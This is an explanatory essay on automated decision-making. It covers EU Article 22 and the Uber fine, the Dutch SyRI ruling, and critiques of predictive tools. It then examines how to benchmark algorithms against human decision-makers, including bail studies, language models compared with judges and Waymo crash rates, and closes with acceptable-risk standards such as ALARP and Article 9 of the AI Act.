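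In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. For example, a lender wouldn't lose the exception simply because it could have employed loan officers. European regulators have read "necessary" more strictly, so that a company couldn't use the exception if it had a less intrusive way to reach its goal.

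The Commission presents this as a clarification. It would be a substantial one, because a person could make almost any decision that software makes now. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal. The existing Article 22 governed the largest case so far.

### Uber's automatic suspensions

That case began in 2020, when a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers in France. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority took over because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

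On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber a further €824,990,000 for automated decisions. Only one fine under the GDPR has been larger. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some accounts whose ratings stayed low. The authority found that no human had taken part in these decisions, that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about them, and that Uber had since stopped the violations.

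Uber disputes an important part of this, denying in Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It says the suspensions for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise the fare, were usually brief and that a person reviewed any such case before the account was closed permanently. In *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, Gore-Langton (2026) reports only that Uber "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently by automation alone, which would imply that it once did. Gore-Langton quotes Uber's statement from Reuters, so the denial Reuters reports is probably the more accurate account of Uber's position.

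Even if Uber proved its point about permanent deactivations, the courts would still have to decide whether a temporary suspension affects a driver significantly enough to fall under Article 22. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, stressed that drivers suddenly lost their income. Suspensions of an hour and of three weeks are both temporary, but only the longer one is likely to leave a driver unable to pay the rent.

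Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because, by its count, it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count covers one year and one reason for deactivation, while the case covers several years and also includes suspensions for suspected fraud. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million a driver, therefore leaves out other drivers in the case. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, not per driver.

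A low error rate would not have excused Uber's breach, because even a system that suspended only real fraudsters would have needed human involvement or one of the three exceptions.

Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October 2026 no court had given a final ruling. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

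### The SyRI judgment

In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication"), a system for detecting welfare fraud, without deciding whether the system made automated decisions. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes the system in detail and supports the outcome of the case. Zuiderveen Borgesius sits on the editorial board of a journal published by one of the groups that brought the case.

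Dutch authorities, including the tax office, welfare bodies and municipalities, sent personal data to the Information Bureau. The law allowed 17 categories of data, each of which could cover a lot of data. The bureau replaced names with codes, linked the files and compared them with a list of risk indicators. It then restored the identities of the people in suspicious cases and sent those cases to the welfare ministry, which examined them further.

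The government published a few examples of indicators, such as a sharp rise in someone's bank balance within a year, or two people living together while reporting separate addresses, which can bring them higher benefits. It kept the risk model, the algorithm and the ministry's method of examination secret. It withheld the details even from the judges and parliament, arguing that fraudsters could use them to avoid detection.

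The claimants argued that a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22. The court agreed that a report could significantly affect someone, even though the report had no legal effect. It declined to say whether a report met the rest of Article 22's definition, because the main claim concerned the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

An interference with that right must be necessary and strike a fair balance. The court accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do so. The law failed because it was too opaque for anyone to verify whether the intrusion was proportionate. People had no right to be told that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them. The law also let the state use almost any kind of personal data.

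The judges also saw a risk of discrimination. The state had run SyRI only in poor districts, and the links SyRI drew between data could have reflected low income or a migrant background. The court didn't find that SyRI had discriminated, but discrimination would have been hard to detect because the model was secret.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the judgment's immediate effects are limited, because the court ruled on the SyRI law and not on fraud detection in general. A more open system that used less data might be upheld. The state's worry about fraudsters is also partly justified, since a person who knows that a sudden rise in savings attracts attention can spread the deposits out. But an office can test a secret model and publish its error rates without revealing the indicators. The state gave the court no such evidence and asked it to accept the balance largely on trust.

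### The case against predicting people's futures

*Against Predictive Optimization*, a 2023 paper by Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan, criticises systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then decide how to treat that person based on the prediction. A typical example is software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, to help a judge decide on bail. Greater openness would not satisfy the researchers, who reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight consequential systems and found that the same set of objections applied to each.

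One objection to automation is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a court date, but that doesn't make jail the right response. She may simply forget. In field studies in New York, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah found that text message reminders cut missed court dates by about a fifth.

The available data may also be a poor measure of what a tool is meant to predict. Developers want to predict crime but usually have arrest records, which depend partly on where the police patrol. A benefits office that trains a tool on past investigations has the same problem, because it knows little about the people it never investigated.

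There is also a limit to how much anyone can predict. In 2020, Salganik and colleagues gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of variables for each child from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. These results don't prove that every social outcome is as hard to predict, but they are a reason to doubt a vendor who promises to predict a child's future from a file.

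Decisions based on predictions are also difficult to appeal. A defendant in jail can't prove that she would have come to court, whereas a claimant can prove her rent with a lease.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful, rather than critics having to show that it is. Their argument applies less directly to the hypothetical benefits tool, which looks for errors already present in an application. It would apply fully if the office began scoring people on how likely they were to commit fraud next year.

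Refusing to automate a decision leaves the existing process in place, and that process may be worse. Judges who set bail are also making predictions, usually without a record of how often they were right. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) estimates, from a simulation of New York bail decisions, that an algorithm could have cut crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people. If even half of that reduction is achievable, banning the algorithm would also harm people.

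The reply shows that an organisation should consider the harm of rejecting automation, but not that every prediction tool beats the people it would replace. A simulation on old cases doesn't show how judges would use the scores. The reply also assumes that somebody has to make the prediction. The court could send reminders to everyone, and the benefits office could investigate a random sample of claims or redesign a form that confuses honest people. If one of these works, the organisation doesn't have to choose between a flawed model and a flawed official.

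Wang and colleagues are right to put the burden of evidence on developers when a mistake could lead to someone losing their liberty or home. But the same burden would delay useful tools that could do very little harm, such as one that decides who gets an extra reminder.

### Australia's disability insurance bill

EU law restricts automated decisions, but a 2026 Australian bill would allow more of them. The bill, "Securing the NDIS For Future Generations", would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations" in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with disabilities. According to iTnews, an Australian technology publication, the term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. The law has usually required a person's judgement for such decisions.

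Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objects that the bill would let the minister automate such judgements where people's most basic rights are at stake. He wants much stronger safeguards against wrong or unlawful decisions and warns that the bill would instead make automated NDIS decisions harder to review.

The main arguments for such a power are speed and consistency. Two officials may give different amounts of support to people with the same needs, while a program would treat identical entries identically. The definition also covers minor discretionary decisions, such as accepting a form that arrives a day late, which few people would mind leaving to software. But consistency is fair only if the entries capture what matters. Two people who tick the same boxes about washing and dressing may need different amounts of support if one has a partner at home and the other lives alone.

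Since November 2025, human assessors in Australian aged care have had to enter their findings into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which then sets the person's level of funding. iTnews reports that many people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened were placed at a lower level of support, and that assessors couldn't override the result. The department has received 834 requests for internal review, but calculating an error rate would require the total number of assessments and the outcomes of the reviews. Preventing assessors from correcting mistakes they can see is a serious fault at any error rate.

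Parliament could narrow the NDIS power by letting software approve requests but sending every refusal or reduction to a person. Wrong approvals would still cost public money, but an official would have a chance to catch the worst mistakes, in which someone would lose support because a program misjudged their needs.

The NDIS proposal was still a bill when iTnews reported on it in mid-2026. A separate bill to ensure that assessors can override the aged-care tool had passed the Senate but not the lower house. The government had also asked the Attorney-General to develop a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, after the Royal Commission on Robodebt called for better legal and ethical governance of them. If Parliament passes the NDIS bill before that framework is ready, the agency will be able to automate judgements about disabled people's needs without general safeguards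 in place.

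## Choosing what to compare the system with

An office that may lawfully give a task to software still has to find out whether the software does it well. Without a benchmark, the office has to compare the software with something else. The same tool can look impressive or mediocre depending on what it is compared with, so a supplier that chooses the comparison has a large influence on the result.

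### The benefits tool against other methods

Suppose the benefits office can investigate only 1,600 of its 10,000 applications. The invented figures below show what it would find if it chose them in different ways.

| Way of choosing | Checks | Cases found | Sound applications investigated | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Random selection | 1,600 | 160 | 1,440 | 840 |
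| Simple rule (highest rents first) | 1,600 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Current caseworkers | 1,600 | 650 | 950 | 350 |
| The tool | 1,600 | 700 | 900 | 300 |
| Everyone as good as the top caseworker | 1,600 | 750 | 850 | 250 |

The tool finds more than four times as many cases as random selection, and the caseworkers find four times as many. A supplier could truthfully advertise the tool's result, but it is no reason to replace the caseworkers. Random checks are more useful for estimating how many cases the office misses.

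The tool finds 50 more cases than the caseworkers and investigates 50 fewer honest people. It does better on both counts, so the office can prefer it without deciding how much worse a missed case is than a wrong flag. The office can avoid that decision only because both make the same number of checks. If the caseworkers made 1,000 checks and found 450 cases, the tool would find 250 more with its 1,600 checks but would also investigate 350 more honest people, and the office would have to decide whether finding the extra cases justified the extra investigations.

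The tool beats the simple rule by 100 cases, which may not justify the cost of building and maintaining it, especially as a claimant can understand and challenge a rule about high rents. In the contest to predict how American children's lives would turn out, a model with four variables did nearly as well as the best entries, so a supplier should have to show that its complicated model beats a simple one.

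Using the top caseworker as the standard risks mistaking luck for skill. If ten equally good caseworkers each made 160 checks, they would find 65 cases on average, and the top one would typically find about 75 by chance alone. Multiplying 75 by ten gives the 750 in the table. To learn whether anyone is really better, the office would have to identify its top performer on one batch of files and measure her performance again on another.

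Comparing the tool with no intervention shows whether the checks are worth making. The tool finds 700 cases but also leads to 900 needless investigations. Leaving aside the investigators' wages, using it does more good than harm only if finding a case is worth at least 1.3 times as much as sparing an honest person an investigation (900 ÷ 700). For random checks, the ratio would have to be at least nine.

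Totals also don't show which cases each method finds. If 500 cases appear on both lists, the tool alone finds another 200 and the caseworkers alone find another 150. The office might then do best to divide the checks between the tool and the caseworkers, particularly if the 150 include the largest frauds.

### Measuring what people do now

Few offices could produce the caseworkers' figure of 650, because they have never measured it. One way to study human practice is to have several people decide the same files independently. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe such a test at an insurance company. Executives wrote realistic descriptions of customers, and underwriters each set a premium for them without consulting each other. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the pair's average, so if two quotes averaged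 $10,000, one would typically be about $7,250 and the other about $12,750.

A test like this reveals disagreement even when nobody knows the right premium. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because ten caseworkers can all make the same mistake. The benefits office could also measure accuracy by using old files that an investigation has already settled. People may read more carefully when they know about the test, so they could do better on it than in their usual work.

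The alternative is to study real decisions in places that assign cases more or less at random. Each official then gets a similar mix of cases, so large differences in outcome come mainly from the officials. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag analysed about 140,000 decisions by American immigration judges. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another in the same building to 88%. If the two had comparable cases, at least 83% of these applicants would have got a different decision from the other judge. Equal rates wouldn't have proved that the judges were consistent, since two judges who each grant half of all applications might choose opposite halves.

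*The Judge Variable* (2025) describes recruiting judges for controlled tests as impractical, and instead trains separate models on the past rulings of identified judges. Researchers can give all of these models the same case, but any difference in the results might come from a model imitating its judge poorly.

When two officials in the same building practise very differently, a tool has no single human practice to match. Their office should publish the range of its officials' results as well as the average.

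### When the decision hides the answer

Testing a tool on old files also runs into what researchers call the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome of a case. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determined which outcomes anyone could observe, as in bail decisions.

1. A judge releases some defendants and jails the others.
2. The released defendants either come to court or don't, so the record shows how each release turned out.
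3. The jailed defendants have no chance to miss court, and nobody learns what they would have done.
4. A researcher later runs an algorithm on the same files. If it would jail someone whom the judge released, the record shows what that person did. If it would release someone whom the judge jailed, the record is blank.

The researcher could fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files. But a judge may have jailed someone because of something that isn't in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom. The assumption would then make the algorithm look safer than it is.

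*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) offers a partial solution to the problem of missing outcomes. Where experts nearly always make the same decision about a certain kind of case, developers can train a model on that decision in place of the missing outcome. This is sensible if the experts agree because they know something, but if they agree because they share a prejudice, the model will learn the prejudice as if it were fact.

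The benefits office would have the same problem with last year's files. If the tool flags 1,600 of them and the caseworkers investigated only 1,000 of those, nobody knows how many of the other 600 flags are right. The office can avoid this problem with a live trial, as Amsterdam did when it compared a welfare screening model with its caseworkers, provided it investigates everyone flagged by either the tool or the caseworkers. A court can't run such a trial as easily, because it would have to release people whom a judge thought dangerous.

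### The New York bail study

In their bail simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used differences between judges to compensate for the missing outcomes. They trained an algorithm on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information the judges had at the hearing. The courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others.

Suppose a lenient judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 900, of whom 90 miss court. A strict judge sees 1,000 similar defendants and releases 800, of whom 70 miss court. The algorithm then selects the 100 people it rates riskiest from the 900 the lenient judge released, and 50 of those 100 had missed court. Jailing all 100 would have left 800 people free, of whom 40 missed court, compared with 70 of the 800 the strict judge released. These outcomes are all known because the lenient judge released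 all 900.

This method can show what would happen if lenient judges jailed more people, but not what would happen if strict judges released more. It also tests a combination of judge and algorithm, since the lenient judge has jailed 100 people before the algorithm makes its choice.

Kleinberg and colleagues' best-known estimates are that the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7%, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. They had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records, so the figures depend partly on the assumption that the judges had no important information beyond those records.

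Another finding makes that assumption more plausible. The judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court. If the judges had noticed something reassuring about these people, far fewer of them should have missed court. The study's 2017 working paper suggests that judges were reacting to "noise", meaning case details with no real connection to risk.

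A later study, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022), also used the near-random assignment of New York judges, this time to estimate the average risk of misconduct among all white and all Black defendants. When a judge releases nearly everyone in a group, the misconduct rate among those released is close to the rate for the whole group. The study found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates came from judges treating white and Black defendants of equal risk differently. An algorithm that merely matched these judges could therefore repeat this unequal treatment.

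The algorithm's training data also had gaps, because it included outcomes only for people whom judges had released. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) built bail algorithms that correct for the missing outcomes. The correction removed discrimination, as they measured it, and made the predictions more accurate. The 2018 algorithm may therefore have been less fair than it could have been, and its accuracy may have been understated too.

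Algorithmic recommendations can also influence judges who make the final decision themselves. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, recommendations of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 50%. Albright attributes this to judges risking less blame for a defendant's later violent crime if they followed a recommendation. A simulation in which the algorithm decides alone can't capture this effect, so for assisted decisions it is better to compare officials who see the scores with officials who don't.

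None of this overturns the finding that judges released many people at very high risk of missing court, but the percentages are much less reliable as forecasts of what a real court would gain.

### Judges, language models and mercy

A clerk can record a missed court date, but when researchers compare judges with language models on questions of law, they first have to decide what counts as a right answer.

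In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while sympathy influenced the judges and precedent had no clear effect on them. Only about eight judges decided each version, so the experiment can't precisely measure how strong these tendencies were.

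Posner described further experiments in a lecture in April 2026. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, in one of them judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

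The models score higher on obedience to the rule, but Posner isn't persuaded that this makes them better judges. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. He points out that models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision and may leave out what actually influenced the judge. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a post about the first experiment, Posner and Saran say AI should support human judgement and not try to replicate it entirely. An experiment can't prove this, because it is an opinion about what courts are for.

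Whether a departure from the rule is an error or an act of mercy depends on the task. A judge who misreads which state an accident happened in has clearly made an error. Sympathy is harder to classify, because a defendant's likeable character isn't supposed to matter in an appeal about a point of law, but the law often allows a judge to consider it at sentencing. Even legitimate mercy should be reasonably consistent. If one judge spares a defendant whom another would have imprisoned on the same facts, the result depends partly on luck.

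Before a benefits office compares a decision tool with its caseworkers, it has to decide which departures from its rules count as mistakes. Suppose a caseworker accepts a form that arrived a day late because the claimant was in hospital, and the tool refuses it. If the office scores both decisions against the deadline, it will count the caseworker's as a mistake and the tool's as correct, so the tool will score better for being harsher. But if the law allows late forms for good reason, the caseworker was right and the tool was wrong. The office could list the departures the law permits, then have reviewers mark the decisions without knowing which ones a person made.

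### Counting crashes per mile

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers avoids much of this trouble, because a crash is visible whoever was driving and dividing crashes by miles driven gives a rate for both.

The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's robotaxis drove without a human driver, up to January 2025. It compares their crash rates with police records for similar vehicles and roads in the same areas. Waymo had lower rates of crashes involving any injury, serious injury or airbag deployment. Its rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo.

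Waymo researchers carried out that study, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion in its own. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough for a person to have reported them to the police, in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. That is about 1.3 per million miles, 68% below the human rate, which works out at about 4. The rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

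Even here, the two counts aren't directly comparable, because people leave about half of all crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies have had to report even scrapes. The researchers therefore read 736 reports and judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police.

A different human benchmark can also change the result, even when the software's record hardly changes. According to Waymo's own figures up to June 2026, which aren't peer-reviewed, its cars had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.67 in San Francisco. The reduction compared with human drivers was larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) because the human benchmark was more than three times as high there.

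Empty cars also distort the comparison, because they have no passengers to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined driverless crashes across several companies and found that 28% of the more serious ones involved an injury, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. About half of the driverless cars were empty. Among those carrying passengers, the share with an injury was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This concerns how often a crash injures someone, not how often the cars crash, so it doesn't cancel the lower crash rates.

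Britain has chosen to compare self-driving vehicles with drivers who are safer than average. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, safety principles must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on those principles, explains that the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. Britain's law commissions had also considered two other standards, being as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault and being safer than the average driver overall.

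The draft describes careful and competent driving through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The UK government says it set no numerical target because too few self-driving vehicles are on British roads to produce statistically useful results soon, and because crash figures arrive only after it has authorised a vehicle. Some respondents thought the standard too low, and people in public workshops found it ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more definite version, in which a careful and competent driver is one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. The British consultation closed in September, and BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027.

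The benefits office could adapt the Dutch idea by comparing its tool with caseworkers it would trust to train others. This standard is higher than the average caseworker's performance and depends less on luck than the top score in a single year.

### Whether matching the average is enough

The case for accepting average human performance is that rejecting a tool that does equally well prevents no harm and may use up money or time that could help other people. If the tool is slightly better, delaying it lets avoidable mistakes continue. Streetsblog NYC (2026), a transport news site, argues, however, that human drivers are far too low a standard. An average leaves out who suffers the errors and how often, yet both arguments rely on it as a sufficient description of them.

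Suppose 9,000 honest people apply for a benefit every year for five years. The caseworkers wrongly flag 10% of them for investigation each year, and so does the tool. Either way, there are 4,500 wrong flags. If the caseworkers' mistakes are independent of one another, they fall on about 3,700 different people, most of whom are investigated once. If the tool sees the same details each year and nobody changes it, it flags the same 900 people five times. Real caseworkers share training and prejudices, so their mistakes aren't fully independent, but a person misjudged by one caseworker has some chance of being judged correctly by another.

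Waymo's cars show how a fleet can repeat an error. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. By November 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses, according to an email from the federal road safety regulator to the company (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In December, Waymo announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles.

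Another car passed a bus on 12 January 2026, this time after a person made a mistake. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by America's transport accident investigators, the car stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant, who wrongly answered that the bus did not have its signals on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

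Human drivers often pass school buses illegally. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, says that the district reported thousands of violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers. The counts don't show whether Waymo cars or human drivers were more likely to pass a bus, because that depends on how often each came across one. They also don't make the fleet's record acceptable, because a company that knows its cars share a particular fault can predict where it will happen again.

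Shared errors can be easier to correct than the mistakes of thousands of individual drivers, because a single correction can reach every vehicle. But somebody has to notice the pattern first, and it may barely affect the overall crash rate. The school-bus violations could continue while the fleet's crash rate stayed low, especially since the January incident involved no crash.

The average is therefore a reasonable minimum when errors are mild, scattered and easy to put right. It isn't enough when a system can repeat a serious mistake, even if the system is better overall than the people it replaces. The office also needs to look for groups of similar cases that keep going wrong, and to decide what to do when it finds one. In Austin, the school district asked Waymo to stop running its cars while buses were collecting children. The company refused, according to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates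 Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep driving once it has proof of a repeated violation. If the benefits office discovered that its tool kept flagging honest people with two part-time jobs, it could send those applications to caseworkers until someone fixed the fault, and keep using the tool for the rest.

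## Judging how much risk is acceptable

A tool that does better than the office's caseworkers still puts 900 honest people under investigation, which may be too many. Safety regulators have long faced the same problem with chemical plants and nuclear power stations, and usually phrase it as "how safe is safe enough?"

### Ways to answer "how safe is safe enough?"

One approach is to look at the risks people already tolerate. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies, and that accident statistics would reveal it. He estimated that people accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. Someone claiming welfare benefits can't take the claim elsewhere,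 so by Starr's reasoning a tool that flags possible fraud would have to meet the stricter standard for involuntary risks.

This method's weakness is that people also put up with risks they don't know about or can't escape. More than 200,000 people in Britain went through needless housing benefit reviews, but that doesn't mean they found the error rate acceptable.

The alternative is to ask people what risks they would accept. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues had 76 people in Oregon rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and say how safe each ought to be. Participants thought most were too risky, which counts against Starr's assumption that people accept existing risks. The group was small, and it was unrepresentative because it came from a civic organisation, the League of Women Voters. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan used a similar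 method in their welfare surveys, and the answers varied by country and by whether the respondent claimed benefits.

Regulators can also weigh costs against benefits. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains how it does this in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), where it valued preventing one death at about £1 million. This figure is a way to value small reductions in risk for many people, not the price of a particular person's life. Suppose a precaution cuts the annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 200,000 people. It prevents two deaths a year on average, a benefit worth £2 million, so it passes the test at a cost of £1.5 million a year but not at £3 million.

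British safety law requires more than that. Employers have to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The £3 million precaution could still be compulsory, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is arguably not grossly disproportionate. In the leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which HSE quotes in its guidance, the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine's owner had to secure the roof and sides of an underground road. It held that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry.

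Many regulators copy a figure from another industry instead of working out their own. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung found in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. Regulators agree much less about disasters. The acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry.

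### The British bands for risk of death

HSE divides risks into three regions. It normally rules out an activity in the unacceptable region, whatever its benefits. In the tolerable region, people may run a risk to gain the activity's benefits if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. In the broadly acceptable region, HSE doesn't usually ask for further action. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites, traces the regions to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations.

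| Annual risk of death for one person | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

The upper limits rarely determine whether a risk is accepted. In 1999/2000 the risk for construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. Public concern can also lead the government to regulate a low risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although the historical risk of death was low. HSE calls the figures guidelines and warns against treating them as rigid benchmarks.

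It also confines the limits to risks of death, which is one reason they don't carry over to a wrongful refusal of benefits. Almost any benefits tool would meet them, because a wrong refusal very rarely kills anyone. The office could instead apply the public limit of 1 in 10,000 to wrong flags, but that would allow fewer than one a year among its 9,000 honest applicants. The tool produces 900 a year and the caseworkers 950, so the office would have to abandon both.

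Deaths are also easier to put on one scale than wrongful refusals, which may cost someone £5 for a week or lead to a family's eviction. HSE values injuries by comparing how people rate them with how they rate the risk of death, and researchers could try the same with refusals. The ratings would depend on how long the claimant went without the money and whether they had savings, so this would produce several limits rather than one.

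HSE's treatment of hazardous chemicals in the same document is a better model for the benefits office. HSE limited the concentration of a substance in the air because it usually lacked the data to convert exposure into a probability of harm. These limits still fitted the three regions. The office could likewise decide that stopping someone's payments on a score alone is unacceptable and that sending a needless reminder letter is broadly acceptable. Investigations would fall in between, and the office would have to take every reasonably practicable precaution against investigating people wrongly.

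### Article 9(5) of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also relies on acceptable risk, but it sets no bands. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify the risks, reduce them and keep them under review. Under Article 9(5), both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". High-risk uses include assessing whether people are eligible for public benefits. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties, which now start in December 2027 for uses like this one.

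The Act requires both judgements because small risks add up. If a tool has ten faults and each wrongly flags a different 1% of honest applicants, a provider might accept each fault individually and still wrongly flag 10% of them, the invented tool's rate.

The EU AI Act does not define what makes a risk acceptable. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found that the European Commission's documents, from its 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines, contain no specific method for calculating risk. The provider judges whether a risk is acceptable, at least at first.

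The Commission's original proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces this wording to the EU's rules on medical devices and argues that it doesn't work. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers take cost into account. The bodies that certify devices then complained that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep analysing costs but to put the analysis in a separate document.

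The final Act requires providers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", a phrase from the European Parliament's draft. It omits Parliament's other suggestion, that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable. The difficulty that Fraser and Bello y Villarino identified therefore remains, because one more check is nearly always feasible.

### The case for reasonableness

Fraser and Bello y Villarino would settle where to stop by borrowing from the law of negligence, which asks whether someone took reasonable care. Courts in common law countries consider four factors:

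- how likely the harm is
- how severe it would be
- what a precaution would cost
- how far the precaution would reduce the usefulness of the activity.

Suppose the benefits office could have a caseworker read each of the 1,600 flagged files before anyone opens an investigation. At £10 a file, this would cost £16,000. If the caseworkers caught 300 of the 900 wrong flags, the office would spend about £53 for each needless investigation it avoided. That seems a reasonable price if a flag stops someone's payments. If a flag only leads to a letter asking for a payslip, the office could reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

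The fourth factor means a provider does not have to make a system useless to make it safe. Guidance on medical devices gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which is safer at lower power but does not work if the power is too low. Similarly, the benefits office could eliminate wrong flags by raising the tool's cut-off until it flagged nobody.

A system can also be unreasonable to use at all if it remains too dangerous for the benefit it brings even after its provider has taken every feasible precaution.

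One objection is that a company deciding whether a precaution costs too much has an interest in the answer. Even courts, which have the authority to weigh costs against risks, struggle to do it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept this, but reply that under an "as far as possible" standard providers would still make the same judgement, only out of sight. Providers would look to current industry practice to decide when they had done enough, and that practice changes for commercial reasons. In early 2023, for example, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted from AI, because it feared losing ground to OpenAI.

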